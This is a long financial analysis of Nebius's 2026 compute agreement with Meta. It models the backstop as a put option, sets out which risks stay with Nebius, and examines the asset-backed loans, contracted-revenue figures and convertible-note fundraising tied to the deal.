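Suppose a Nebius cluster opens when other customers would pay $3 billion a year for it, the same as Meta's price, and market prices then fall by 40%. Nebius's loss depends on whether Meta has reserved the cluster, has only promised to buy leftover capacity, or has promised nothing.

Prices could fall that much without a collapse in demand. The Energy Mag (2026) reported that the four large contracts Nebius signed in the second quarter of 2026 bring in $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt, compared with about $12 million across its 2026 capacity. A 40% fall from $20 million would only return prices to $12 million.

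### Three arrangements compared

The table shows what the cluster would earn in a year. It assumes that other customers would rent all of it at the market price, that Meta's price stays at $3 billion, and that Nebius may refuse lower offers and leave the capacity for Meta.

| Arrangement | Prices fall 40% | Prices do not change | Prices rise 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long contract | $1.8 billion | $3 billion | $4.2 billion |
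| Dedicated capacity | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Backstop | $3 billion | $3 billion | $4.2 billion |

If the fall came on the first day and lasted five years, the uncovered cluster would earn $9 billion and the covered one $15 billion.

The gap is wider after costs. Six of the hypothetical $1 billion clusters described earlier would cost $6 billion to buy and $600 million a year to run. At Meta's price, they would earn this $3 billion a year, recover their purchase price in two and a half years and bring in another $6 billion by the end of the fifth, before interest. At the lower market price, they would need the full five years to recover their purchase price.

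Nebius has little margin to absorb such a fall. In the first quarter of 2026, the direct cost of its services was 26% of revenue, and depreciation and amortization were 53% (Nebius, 2026). Had every price been 40% lower, those two costs would have exceeded revenue by about $76 million, before spending on research, sales or administration. Contracts already signed would delay such a loss, but Nebius's ordinary contracts last three years at most.

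### The backstop as a put option

Someone who owns shares and a put option on them can sell at the market price or at the option's set price, whichever is higher. Nebius is in much the same position with the covered clusters. If M is what other customers would pay in a year and P is Meta's price, then:

Nebius's yearly revenue = the larger of M and P = M + (P − M, if that is above zero)

The part in brackets is the amount the option adds. After a 40% fall in prices, it is 3 − 1.8 = $1.2 billion a year, which is also how much Meta pays above the market price. When prices rise, it is zero, and Nebius sells to someone else.

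The backstop is an option, so it is worth more when prices are harder to predict. If a 40% rise and a 40% fall are equally likely, uncovered capacity and dedicated capacity both earn $3 billion a year on average, while backstopped capacity earns $3.6 billion. If the equally likely moves were 20% instead, backstopped capacity would average $3.3 billion. GPU rents roughly doubled within months in 2026, so a promise like Meta's could be worth a lot even if Nebius never uses it.

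Buyers of put options normally pay for them. Nebius has not disclosed a fee, and it probably compensated Meta in other ways, with early access to Vera Rubin and perhaps a lower price on the dedicated capacity.

The comparison with a share option is weaker in one respect, because selling to Meta probably commits the capacity for the rest of the five years, and Nebius gives up any later recovery in prices. Suppose prices are 40% below Meta's when the cluster opens. Nebius could sell the capacity to Meta at once for $15 billion, or first rent it out for a year at $1.8 billion. If prices then rose to 20% above Meta's and stayed there, Nebius would earn $16.2 billion over the five years. If they stayed low and it sold to Meta after the first year, it would earn $13.8 billion. Nebius could therefore gain or lose $1.2 billion by waiting, which makes sense only if a recovery is more likely than not.

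### What the comparison depends on

If Meta's price fully tracked the market, Meta would pay $1.8 billion a year after the fall. The backstop would then protect Nebius from having no tenant, but not from lower prices.

Meta's accounts suggest that the price is fixed. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, put the company's maximum obligation for capacity of this kind at $14.72 billion. The maximum was the same at the end of June, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026), and still about $14.7 billion in the October filing, although rents had risen steeply by then. If Meta's price moved with the market, the maximum should have moved too, unless the contract also sets a limit in dollars. But $14.72 billion would be an odd limit to agree on, so it seems more likely that the figure was calculated from fixed prices.

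Nebius must also be free to turn down low offers. Suppose it had to accept them, and other customers offered to take 80% of the capacity at 40% below Meta's price, while no other customer wanted the rest. Nebius would earn $1.44 billion from them and $600 million from Meta, for a total of $2.04 billion instead of $3 billion.

The evidence is mixed on whether Nebius can freely choose between selling the capacity to Meta and selling it to others. Boroditsky's phrase "at our discretion" implies that it can, but Meta wrote that its obligation may fall if the provider "is able to sell such capacity to other customers". Read strictly, Meta's wording could reduce its obligation whenever Nebius can find another buyer, even if Nebius dislikes the price.

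The value of Meta's commitment also depends on when prices fall. If other customers rent the cluster for two years and prices drop just as they leave, the commitment is worth $3.6 billion over the remaining three years, but only if the capacity they return counts as unsold.

Finally, the example assumes that the market price starts equal to Meta's. By the summer of 2026 it was probably well above Meta's, in which case Nebius would bear the first part of any loss from falling prices. If Meta had agreed to something like $12 million per megawatt a year, $3 billion a year would pay for 250 megawatts, and other customers paying $20 million would bring in $5 billion for the same capacity. A 40% fall in the market price would then cost Nebius $2 billion a year and Meta nothing, because the price would only have come down to Meta's. Revenue from other customers would fall to $1.8 billion only if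 the market price dropped 64%.

### The risks that stay with Nebius

The next table shows who bears each risk, assuming that Meta's price is fixed and Nebius may choose its buyer. The entries on costs and faults are partly inferred because the detailed terms are not public.

| Risk | Dedicated capacity | Backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Too few buyers during the five years | Meta | Meta |
| Market prices fall below Meta's price | Meta | Meta |
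| Newer chips make the GPUs less attractive during the five years | Meta | Meta |
| Construction is late | Mostly Nebius | Mostly Nebius |
| Building or equipment costs more than planned | Nebius, unless the price adjusts | Nebius, unless the price adjusts |
| The service fails | Nebius, within the liability limits | Nebius, within the liability limits |
| GPUs and buildings earn little after the five years | Nebius | Nebius |
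| Meta does not pay | Nebius | Nebius |

In its first-quarter results, Nebius said its main risks included delays and high costs in bringing data centres online, difficulty securing equipment, dependence on key suppliers and failure to sustain customer demand. Meta's promise addresses the demand risk, but it does not help Nebius finish its data centres.

Delay costs Nebius money even though Meta's five-year period starts only on deployment. If $6 billion of GPUs sit idle for six months because a building is unfinished, Nebius pays $240 million in interest at an annual rate of 8%. The chips also get closer to being replaced by a newer generation before they have brought in any revenue. In a weak market, Nebius could also lose the buyer if the delay is long.

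Nebius carries much of the construction risk. It owns around 75% of its data centre footprint, a larger share than competitors such as CoreWeave, according to Morningstar's *This European AI Cloud Stock Is Up Over 300% for the Year*. Ownership gives it more control over the work but also makes it responsible for more of the problems. Leasing would not remove the risk of delay, as the capacity that was delayed in November 2026 was in data centres that other companies own.

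Cost overruns reduce the profit on a fixed-price contract. If the $6 billion of equipment cost $7.2 billion instead, Nebius would need three years to recover the cost at Meta's price rather than two and a half, and the surplus after five years would fall from $6 billion to $4.8 billion, before interest. Higher electricity and repair costs would also reduce the profit unless the contract lets Nebius pass them on. Nebius raised its capital expenditure forecast for 2026 from $16–20 billion in February to $27 billion in November, but that could reflect more capacity as well as higher prices.

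The cost of service failures is harder to estimate. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs at once, and a fault in the network between them can stop work on all of them. At $3 billion a year, the cluster earns $250 million a month, so a 10% fee reduction for poor service would cost Nebius $25 million a month. If the faults continued, Meta might be entitled to end the contract. If Meta had too much computing capacity of its own, it would have more reason to check whether Nebius had met every service standard.

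Most of Nebius's planned capacity is outside the specified clusters, and a slump would affect all of that capacity. Suppose that Nebius earns $3 billion a year from covered capacity and $9 billion from uncovered capacity. Once every uncovered contract has been renewed at the 40% lower price, total revenue falls from $12 billion to $8.4 billion. Revenue still falls by 30%, compared with 40% without the backstop.

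### What the GPUs are worth after five years

ServerNews reported that Nebius's target of breaking even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027 assumes that it depreciates computing equipment over five years. Depreciation on $6 billion of GPUs would then be $1.2 billion a year, assuming no resale value.

This schedule closely matches the agreement, because depreciation and Meta's obligation would both start at about the time of deployment and the GPUs' book value would reach zero as the obligation ended. If Nebius used six years instead, it would still have $1 billion of their cost to write off when Meta left. Uncovered GPUs are more exposed, because if their customers left after three years and nobody replaced them, $2.4 billion of the original cost would remain on the books with no income to offset it.

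Nebius keeps whatever the GPUs earn after the fifth year. With running costs of $600 million a year, they would have to rent for more than a fifth of their original rental price to be worth running. At two-fifths, they would earn $600 million a year after those costs, and Nebius would already have paid for the equipment.

Nebius might replace old GPUs that still work, because newer ones could earn more from the same space and electricity. Electricity is one of the things neoclouds find hardest to get. If demand were weak, Nebius could not rent out the old GPUs at good prices and would have no reason to buy new ones, but it would still owe rent on any leased building for years.

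### What Meta gains

Meta has taken on a possible cost of $15 billion, and its clearest benefit in return is the early access to Vera Rubin that Nebius mentioned in the announcement. Bloomberg Law described Meta's spending as part of an effort to compete with the best frontier models, and a company trying to catch up would value new chips more if it got them before its rivals.

Meta's claim on spare capacity is useful mainly because Meta has found its computing needs hard to forecast. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2025) said these needs had grown meaningfully, even compared with its expectations three months earlier. With the backstop, Meta has a possible source of extra capacity without having to reserve all of it in advance.

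But the claim is weak, because other customers come first. When GPUs are scarce, those customers will probably take all the capacity, leaving Meta with none when it needs it most. When GPUs are plentiful, Meta could rent them elsewhere, probably for less. The claim helps most between these extremes, for example if Meta had work ready to run when a covered cluster opened and Nebius had not yet found other customers for it.

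Meta may also gain from helping a supplier grow. A neocloud that faces less risk of empty clusters can build more capacity, and Meta is one of the few customers large enough to rent whole clusters. But neither company has given this as a reason, and every other buyer of computing capacity would share the benefit. Early access to the chips therefore better explains why Meta accepted the risk.

Committing to capacity years ahead also has disadvantages. BTW Media pointed out that Meta's data centre leases require it to match buildings it contracted for years ago with changing server densities, networks and heat loads. Under the backstop, Meta could have to accept GPUs that are already two or three years old when it starts paying for them, at the price agreed in 2026.

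### How Meta reports the commitment

Separately from its firm commitments, Meta reports a contingent obligation, meaning one that depends on something that may not happen, to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years. It does not name the provider, but the amount, the period and the reduction for sales to other customers match the Nebius backstop, and these were the first quarterly accounts after the companies signed.

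The dedicated capacity is presumably part of the firm commitments, which Meta calls non-cancelable. These totalled $237.67 billion at the end of March 2026 and were mostly for cloud capacity from other companies and for Meta's own servers, data centres and devices. They reached $349.31 billion by the end of June, as Arkolith reported, and $454.52 billion by the end of September, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). The backstop equalled about 3% of the September total.

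Some totals in the press combine the two. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), put Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion. That is the sum of the non-cancelable commitments, $355.7 billion of leases that had not yet started, and the whole $14.7 billion. Including the whole $14.7 billion assumes that Nebius's other customers will take none of the covered capacity.

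The maximum stayed the same from March to September even though Nebius was selling a lot of capacity for 2027. Nebius may not yet have sold any capacity in the specified clusters, or Meta may lower the figure only once another customer is using a cluster. The accounts don't include the method, so the unchanged figure is not evidence that the clusters had failed to attract buyers.

### If Meta has too much capacity as well

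The backstop moves risk from Nebius to Meta, but it also concentrates that risk. A glut of computing capacity large enough to leave Nebius's clusters empty would probably leave Meta with idle data centres too. Meta would then have to buy more capacity when it least needed it, and possibly when its own AI products were disappointing. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the amount a company owes rises in the same conditions that make it less able or willing to pay.

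Meta could try to resell the surplus. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg hinted at a cloud business in July 2026. But sales by Meta would add to the glut and push down the prices Nebius could charge for its uncovered clusters.

The objection is weaker if prices fall because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Those chips would reduce the rent on older ones even while demand for AI was growing. Meta would then overpay for the older GPUs, but it might still need all its capacity, including Nebius's.

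Nearly all of Nebius's contracted revenue was already due from Microsoft and Meta. The Microsoft contract, the first Meta contract and the dedicated capacity are together worth $32.4 billion. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Nebius had $33.6 billion of contracted revenue still to earn at the end of March 2026. Even if all its revenue in the previous six months had come from Microsoft and Meta, the two would still have accounted for about 95% of that $33.6 billion.

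New customers have since reduced that share. ServerNews put Nebius's remaining contracted revenue at $38.7 billion at the end of September. By the same method, Microsoft and Meta accounted for 78% to 84% of it, depending on how much revenue Nebius had already earned from their contracts. The estimate counts each contract at its basic value and excludes the backstop.

Using the backstop would reverse some of this progress. Meta's two firm contracts equal 39% of the September total, before subtracting revenue already earned. If Meta had to buy the full $15 billion as well, its share would rise to 56%. Nebius would avoid having to find many customers in a slump, but it would depend more on Meta.

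Meta has to honour the backstop and can afford to. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion and operating income of $13 billion. The backstop would cost it $3 billion a year, or $750 million a quarter, which is about 6% of that operating income, even if it had no use for the GPUs. Operating income was 37% lower than a year earlier, but the quarter included a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement over teenagers' mental health.

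Meta has other large bills to pay. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on it, which Meta intends to appeal. Rijo calculated that interest on the penalty would be about $3.75 billion a year while the judgment stands, more than the backstop would cost in a year. Meta also had about $121.4 billion to pay in 2027 under existing contracts, 金融界 reported. In a severe slump, Nebius would therefore be one of many suppliers seeking payment from Meta, and not among the largest, though these obligations do not make a default likely.

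At least one supplier has obtained security for Meta's promise to buy. At the end of March 2026, Meta had set aside $5 billion in money market funds under a purchase agreement with a company it did not name, and it could not use the money for anything else until it had made the purchases. Nebius has not announced any similar security for the backstop.

A dispute is more likely than a refusal to pay. Meta could argue that a cluster was late, that it did not work well enough, or that Nebius had not tried hard enough to sell it. Nebius might lower the price to stay on good terms with a customer it depended on. Even a large discount could still leave it better off than having no agreement. If the market fell 40%, a 20% discount would reduce Meta's payment from $3 billion to $2.4 billion a year, still a third more than the $1.8 billion available elsewhere.

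The reply largely addresses the worry about payment during the five years, but not about what happens afterwards. The Microsoft contract runs through 2031, and the first dedicated orders should end in 2032 if Nebius delivers them on time. Both customers build their own data centres, and if they have too much capacity by then, Nebius could lose its two largest sources of income within about a year of each other.

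## How the contract supports borrowing

Nebius has to pay for most of Meta's GPUs before it has earned much rent on them. It can use the contract to raise the money through asset-backed financing, which is borrowing secured by specific equipment and the customer payments it earns. Nebius took its first loan of this kind, for about $775 million, in July 2026.

### How asset-backed financing works

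Nebius sets up a separate company for one deployment. This company owns the GPUs and the right to the customer's payments. It borrows from banks in its own name and pledges its assets as security. Nebius usually pledges its shares in the company as well, so that if the loan isn't repaid, the lenders can take over a working cluster with a paying customer rather than just the used GPUs.

The customer pays its monthly fees to the separate company. Under a typical loan agreement, the company covers its running costs first, then interest and principal, and passes whatever remains to Nebius. Many agreements also require a cash reserve and let lenders stop payments to Nebius if income falls below an agreed level.

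If Nebius itself became insolvent, its other creditors would normally have no direct claim on the separate company's GPUs or income. The lenders can therefore focus less on Nebius's finances and more on the customer's, and they charge less if the customer has a strong credit rating. In September 2025, Nebius planned to borrow against the Microsoft contract on terms it expected to be "enhanced by the credit quality of the counterparty".

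The lenders depend on Nebius as an operator as well as on Meta's good credit rating. Meta could owe nothing for a cluster that Nebius delivers too late or cannot keep running, even if Meta is able to pay.

Nebius's other creditors also lose out each time it pledges a contract to a bank. Its convertible notes are unsecured, so their holders are left with a weaker claim on the company's safest income.

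Other neoclouds borrow in much the same way. Lambda raised about $1 billion of private debt in August 2026 for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease, according to *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How much a contract can support

Lenders start with the cash a deployment should earn each year after running costs. They divide it by the debt-service coverage ratio they require, which is the cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due in it. This gives the most the borrower can pay them each year. Discounting those payments at the loan's interest rate gives the size of the loan:

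Loan = (C ÷ R) × [1 ÷ (1 + i) + 1 ÷ (1 + i)² + … + 1 ÷ (1 + i)ⁿ]

Here C is the yearly cash flow, R is the required ratio, i is the interest rate and n is the number of years. The formula assumes equal yearly payments that repay the whole loan by the end of year n.

The hypothetical $1 billion cluster described earlier rents for $500 million a year and costs $100 million a year to run, leaving $400 million a year for loan payments. At 6.5% interest over four years, the borrower can borrow 3.426 times the annual payment. If lenders require the $400 million to be at least 1.15 times the annual payment, the borrower can pay 400 ÷ 1.15 = $348 million a year, which supports a loan of $1.19 billion. If they require 2.0 times, it can pay $200 million a year and borrow $0.69 billion.

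| Required ratio | Loan at 6.5% | Loan at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | $1.19 billion | $1.13 billion |
| 1.5 | $0.91 billion | $0.86 billion |
| 2.0 | $0.69 billion | $0.65 billion |

The required coverage ratio affects the size of the loan much more than the interest rate does. Raising the rate from 6.5% to 9% reduces the loan by about 5%, while raising the ratio from 1.15 to 2.0 reduces it by more than 40%. A customer like Meta therefore helps Nebius borrow mainly because lenders will accept a lower ratio, and the lower interest rate is a smaller benefit.

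At a ratio of 1.15, the loan would be larger than the price of the cluster. Lenders seldom lend that much, because a borrower with none of its own money in the equipment has less to lose. They would probably also limit the loan to a share of the cluster's cost, and in this example that limit, rather than the ratio, would determine the size of the loan.

A thin cushion also makes the service terms in the customer contract more important. If poor service reduced Meta's fee by 5%, the cluster would lose $25 million of rent but its running costs would stay the same, so its cash flow would drop to $375 million. With debt payments of $348 million, the ratio of cash flow to debt payments would fall from 1.15 to 1.08. A 10% reduction would leave $2 million a year after the debt payments. If the lenders had required a ratio of 2.0, the borrower would still have $350 million of cash flow after the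 same 10% reduction, but its debt payments would be only $200 million.

### The $775 million loan

Nebius (2026) announced the loan on 17 July. It matures on 31 October 2030 and carries interest at 2.50 percentage points above SOFR, a US benchmark interest rate. The Next Web's *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (2026) put the total rate at roughly 6.8%, which implies a SOFR of about 4.3%. SOFR may have been somewhat lower, because Nebius's chief financial officer, Dado Alonso, described the total rate in August as a mid-single-digit percentage, according to the *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The loan's rate moves with SOFR, so a rise of one percentage point would add up to $7.75 million a year to the interest unless the borrowers have hedged.

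The borrowers are Nebius Compute II LLC in Delaware and Nebius Compute II Oy in Finland. The Energy Mag reported that they pledged substantially all their assets and that the lenders also have security over the shares in them. Nebius Group's guarantees generally cover specified "bad acts" by the borrowers and the work of other Nebius subsidiaries that manage the equipment or provide data centre space, but not the whole debt. The borrowers can't earn the customer's fees without that work, so guaranteeing it partly addresses the lenders' worry about Nebius as an operator.

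The Energy Mag reported that the borrowers must keep a minimum amount of cash and a debt-service coverage ratio of at least 1.15. The banks probably used a higher ratio to decide how much to lend. If they had lent the most that 1.15 allowed, even a slight shortfall in cash flow would put the borrowers in breach of the agreement. With a loan sized at a ratio of 2.0, cash flow could fall 42% below plan before the ratio reached 1.15.

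Ten banks took part in the loan, led by MUFG. Nebius described it as "significantly oversubscribed", meaning that lenders offered more than it wanted to borrow. The borrowers can repay early without a penalty, apart from the usual costs of repaying between interest dates, so Nebius could replace the loan with a cheaper one if lenders become more comfortable with GPUs as security.

The Next Web was more cautious because the value of used GPUs as collateral is still untested. That uncertainty matters less if the customer's payments repay the loan by October 2030, but it would matter a lot if the contract ended early or if much of the principal were not due until the final date.

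Nebius also said that the loan, together with cash from the customer, covers more than 100% of the cost of deploying the GPUs. If this counts only cash the customer had paid by July, Nebius had already recovered everything it spent on the equipment and could use the loan for other clusters. It could instead count all the payments over the life of the contract, in which case the statement means little more than that the contract should earn more than the GPUs cost. Either way, the statement doesn't show what share of the cost the banks financed.

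### The unnamed customer

Nebius said only that the customer had an investment-grade credit rating. Several clues suggest that the customer is Meta and that the contract is the $3 billion one from November 2025, but this is an inference.

The contract appears to be Nebius's first with Meta. Nebius described it as "now in the servicing phase", and it had delivered all of the capacity under the first Meta contract by the end of March. In the same announcement, Nebius said it still had tranches to deliver to Microsoft. The first delivery under the new Meta agreement is not due until early 2027.

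Lenders generally want repayment before a contract expires, and the loan's final date of October 2030 should also meet that condition. Nebius expected the capacity for Meta to be running within three months of signing, so the contract's five years should end between late 2030 and early 2031. The Microsoft contract runs through 2031.

The borrower is Finnish, which is another reason to doubt that the customer is Microsoft. Nebius has a data centre in Finland but serves the Microsoft contract from New Jersey.

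Nebius said it had more than $40 billion of additional contracted revenue from investment-grade customers. If it had pledged the whole Microsoft contract, the two Meta contracts would have totaled only $30 billion, even with the full backstop. If it had pledged the first Meta contract, the others would have totaled at least $44.4 billion.

The loan could still be against only part of the Microsoft contract, since Nebius delivered the first tranche in November 2025 and a bank could lend against that tranche alone. It might also be against a contract with an investment-grade customer that Nebius has not announced. But the first Meta contract fits the evidence better than either of these.

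If the customer is Meta, the banks lent fairly cautiously. The contract brings in an average of $600 million a year, which leaves $480 million if running costs take a fifth of revenue, as in the hypothetical cluster. Repaying $775 million at 6.5% in equal instalments by October 2030 would take about $215 million a year. The coverage ratio would then be a little over 2, nearly twice the required minimum. The banks may have wanted a large cushion, limited the loan to a share of the equipment's cost, or allowed for fees that Meta had paid in advance.

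When Nebius signed the Microsoft contract in September 2025, it expected to borrow against it "in the near term". Its first secured loan came ten months later and was apparently backed by a smaller contract that it had finished delivering. Nebius may therefore find it hard to get the same terms while a cluster is under construction, when lenders also bear the risk that Nebius never completes it.

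For Meta's dedicated capacity, this would mean that Nebius buys the Vera Rubin systems with other money and borrows against them later. It could then spend the loan on its next clusters, as it planned to do with the $775 million. Lambda's loan shows that some lenders will pay for chips before the customer starts using them, though probably not on the same terms. Nebius can also cover the purchase in the meantime with short-term loans, such as its $3.5 billion Citi facility. That facility comes due in October 2027 and has a margin that rises every 90 days, according to *Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

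### Why the dedicated orders are easier to borrow against

Once Nebius delivers a dedicated cluster, a lender can forecast the cluster's income from a single order. Meta is the only customer, the term is five years, and the main uncertainty is whether the service works. The banks financed a similar arrangement in July, although this one uses newer chips.

Income from a cluster under the backstop is less predictable. Other customers may pay more than Meta would, but many will be young companies on contracts of three years or less. Meta's commitment sets a minimum income, and a lender will want to know how much it is and when it applies.

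The loan could nearly double if Meta must take capacity back when another customer leaves. Suppose an AI company rents the $1 billion cluster for two years at $700 million a year, leaving $600 million a year after running costs. If Meta has no obligation once that customer leaves, a cautious lender might count only those two years of income and require a ratio of 2.0. At 6.5% interest, it would lend about $550 million. If Meta must take the cluster back at $500 million a year, the lender can also count on $400 million a year after costs for the rest of the period. At a ratio of 1.15, it could then lend the cluster's full $1 billion cost.

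A gap between customers could also leave too little cash for debt payments. If the first customer left and Meta began paying three months later, the cluster would lose $125 million of rent at Meta's price, reducing its cash flow that year to $275 million. That would comfortably cover the $200 million of debt payments on a loan sized at 2.0, but would fall $73 million short of the payments on a loan sized at 1.15. The lender could ask for a reserve of about that amount, or lend less.

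Nebius's freedom to choose between customers may also worry lenders. If prices fall, Nebius might keep a cluster on the open market, hoping they recover, while the lender would prefer Meta's guaranteed payments. A loan agreement could require Nebius to sell the capacity to Meta after a set number of idle days, or let the lender decide. Either term would reduce the lender's risk, but Nebius would lose some of the flexibility that makes the backstop valuable.

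The backstop is a single order, which also complicates borrowing. A separate borrowing company could hold each dedicated order, but companies that owned different backstopped clusters would have to share one order. If the $15 billion is a limit on purchases, Meta's payments for one cluster could use up the protection for another. Dividing the order could solve this, but Meta might have to agree.

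If a lender were satisfied on all these points, a backstopped cluster could be even better security than a dedicated one, because the loan would have two possible sources of repayment instead of one. Other customers' higher rents would provide a larger cushion while demand was strong, and Meta would provide the income if demand weakened.

### What management told investors in May 2026

Nebius's managers argued for borrowing against the agreement on their first-quarter earnings call, two months before the July loan. According to MarketBeat's transcript, Volozh said the contract "can unlock billions of dollars of capital for our own multi-tenant cloud", at rates that might not otherwise be available. A multi-tenant cloud serves many customers on shared infrastructure, so he meant that Meta's credit could help Nebius pay for capacity that Meta would not use.

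Boroditsky applied this argument to the backstop. He said Meta's promise "will likely allow us to finance the clusters" with loans of this kind, on good terms, even if Nebius sold the capacity to other customers for more. If that works, Nebius would borrow at a rate based partly on Meta's credit while charging other customers higher market prices.

Alonso expected Nebius to raise "significant capital through asset-backed financing" using the Microsoft contract and both Meta contracts. She attributed the attractive terms to the two customers' credit ratings, and did not distinguish the dedicated orders from the backstop.

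The July loan supports Alonso's expectation for a contract that Nebius has finished delivering. It is much weaker evidence for Boroditsky's expectation, which he appropriately qualified with "likely". The customer had already committed to the capacity, so the banks did not have to judge what would happen if it went unsold.

### The $40 billion of further commitments

When Nebius announced the July loan, it presented the deal as a model for borrowing against more than $40 billion of other commitments from investment-grade customers. Alonso gave a similar figure in August, citing about $40 billion of "committed backlog that we can borrow against". The contracts Nebius has announced add up to that amount only if the total includes much of the backstop.

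The table assumes that the July loan used the first Meta contract, which therefore doesn't count as additional.

| Contract | Without the backstop | With the backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, basic value | $17.4 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Meta, dedicated capacity | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Meta, backstop | None | $15 billion |
| Total | $29.4 billion | $44.4 billion |

The firm contracts total $29.4 billion, which is $10.6 billion short of $40 billion. Adding the extra $2 billion that Microsoft may buy would bring the total to $31.4 billion. Even if the first Meta contract also counted, the total would be only $34.4 billion.

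Other customers probably don't explain the difference. At least some of the customers in the second quarter's four large deals were young AI companies with no obvious basis for an investment-grade rating. Even if all four deals were included, the total would still be several billion dollars short. A large unannounced contract could account for the shortfall, but the backstop is a simpler explanation.

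Kataria's June figure of more than $45 billion for Nebius's long-term contracts also includes the whole Meta agreement. The Microsoft contract, the first Meta contract and the full $27 billion add up to $47.4 billion. Without the first Meta contract, worth $3 billion, the total is $44.4 billion, which fits Nebius's "more than $40 billion".

Nebius's remaining performance obligations, the accounting measure of contracted revenue still to come, were $33.59 billion at the end of March 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Did NBIS Beat Earnings?*, and about $37.5 billion at the end of June, according to ServerNews. The June figure covers every customer, including the one behind the July loan, yet it is lower than the $40 billion Nebius announced two weeks later for its other investment-grade customers alone. Nebius must therefore have used a broader measure in the announcement, even though it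 called the $40 billion "contracted revenue".

The broader measure is defensible when discussing borrowing, because Meta's promise could support a loan even if Meta never pays anything under it. But calling the full amount committed revenue is misleading, because Nebius can either sell the covered capacity to other customers or collect from Meta, and only Meta's payments would come from an investment-grade customer.

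Even the accounting measure overstates the future payments lenders can rely on, because it includes services that customers have already paid for. At the end of March, Nebius had $4.78 billion of deferred revenue, which is mostly money received in advance. Subtracting it from the $33.59 billion leaves roughly $28.8 billion still to collect. Boroditsky said in May that the largest technology companies were among the customers making prepayments, so some of the prepaid money probably comes from the contracts Nebius most wants to borrow against.

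Much of the income is also years away. Nebius expected to earn 29% of the March total within two years, 39% in the following two years, and the remaining 32% later. At 6.5% interest, each dollar due in four years supports about 78 cents of borrowing, before the lender applies its coverage ratio.

The July loan gives a rough idea of how much Nebius could raise. If the customer is Meta, the banks lent about 26% of the contract's original value. The same share of the $29.4 billion in firm contracts would be about $7.6 billion. If lenders treated the backstop as favourably as a firm contract, including it would raise the total to $11.5 billion. Nebius could borrow more by accepting a smaller cushion, or less if customers had already prepaid much of the price.

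Nebius needs much more financing for 2027. It expects prepayments and asset-backed loans to cover 75% to 85% of that year's $40 billion to $45 billion of capital expenditure, or between $30 billion and $38 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100%* (2026). At the July proportions, loans against the contracts announced by then would supply between a fifth and two-fifths of that amount, and only if Nebius could borrow against all of them in time. The rest would have to come from customer prepayments or later contracts.

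## What Nebius has raised since March 2026

Between March and August 2026, Nebius raised about $12.9 billion from Nvidia, banks and buyers of convertible notes. In October it arranged to borrow $3.5 billion more from Citi. Meta's payments under its smaller 2025 contract probably back the $775 million loan of July. Nebius has not said that any lender holds security over the March 2026 agreement, although Citi may hold it.

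| Source | Amount | What secures it | Do Meta's payments stand behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment, March | $2 billion | Nothing | Only indirectly |
| Convertible notes, March | $4.34 billion | Nothing | Only indirectly |
| Share sales, second quarter | About $2.8 billion | Nothing | Only indirectly |
| Bank loan, July | $775 million | GPUs and one customer's payments | Probably, under the 2025 contract |
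| Convertible notes, August | $5.75 billion | Nothing | Only indirectly |
| Citi loan, October | $3.5 billion | Most of the borrowers' assets | Possibly |
| Customer prepayments, all of 2026 | More than $9 billion expected | Nebius's duty to deliver | Unclear |

The amounts for share sales and prepayments are less certain than the others. "Only indirectly" means that the investors may have valued Nebius more highly because of Meta's payments but have no claim on them.

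### Nvidia invested before Meta signed

Nvidia agreed to invest on 11 March, two days before Nebius and Meta signed. It received a pre-funded warrant, which is a right to buy shares with almost the whole price paid in advance. According to Nebius' *Private Placement of Pre-Funded Warrant* (2026), the warrant covers 21,065,936 shares, and Nvidia must pay a further $0.0001 for each share when it exercises the warrant. Nvidia paid about $94.94 a share upfront. Nebius owes no interest on the money and never has to repay it.

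Nvidia invested in Nebius before the Meta agreement was publicly announced, so the announcement can't have caused the investment. Nvidia may have known about the talks, since Meta's clusters will use its chips, but it is at least as plausible that the investment influenced the Meta agreement. As part of the investment deal, Nvidia promised to support Nebius's early adoption of its newest systems, including Rubin, and early access to Rubin was probably what Meta wanted most. But Nvidia had already named Nebius among the first Rubin providers in January, so the investment was not the only source of that access.

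### The convertible notes of March

Nebius proposed to sell $3.75 billion of convertible notes on 17 March, the day after it announced the Meta agreement (Nebius, 2026). It increased the amount to $4.0 billion when it priced the notes, and the bank handling the sale bought more under an option, bringing the total to $4.34 billion when the sale closed on 20 March.

Investors accept a lower interest rate on convertible notes in return for a possible gain on the shares. Under the terms Nebius (2026) published, each $1,000 of the notes due in 2031 converts into 5.4579 shares, or one share for every $183.22 lent. That price was 57.5% above the share price at the time.

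The notes cost Nebius more than their interest rates, because it must repay 120% of the original amount if holders keep them to maturity. Including the extra 20%, the notes due in 2031 cost about 4.9% a year and those due in 2033 about 5.1%. Interest is about $78 million a year, and the final repayments would total $5.2 billion.

Holders of the 2031 notes would do better to take shares at maturity only if the share price were above about $220. If it is lower, Nebius needs $3.1 billion in cash in March 2031. The other $2.1 billion falls due in March 2033. Meta's dedicated orders should have ended by then if Nebius delivers them on schedule, so the agreement does little, even indirectly, to help repay the later notes.

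### How much the timing proves

Of Nebius's fundraising since March 2026, the note sale is the most likely to have benefited from the Meta agreement. Investors wanted more notes than Nebius first offered, and Reuters' *Nebius says "well-funded" for AI race after closing $4.3 billion debt raise* (2026) presented the sale, together with the Nvidia and Meta deals, as a sign of investors' interest in AI infrastructure.

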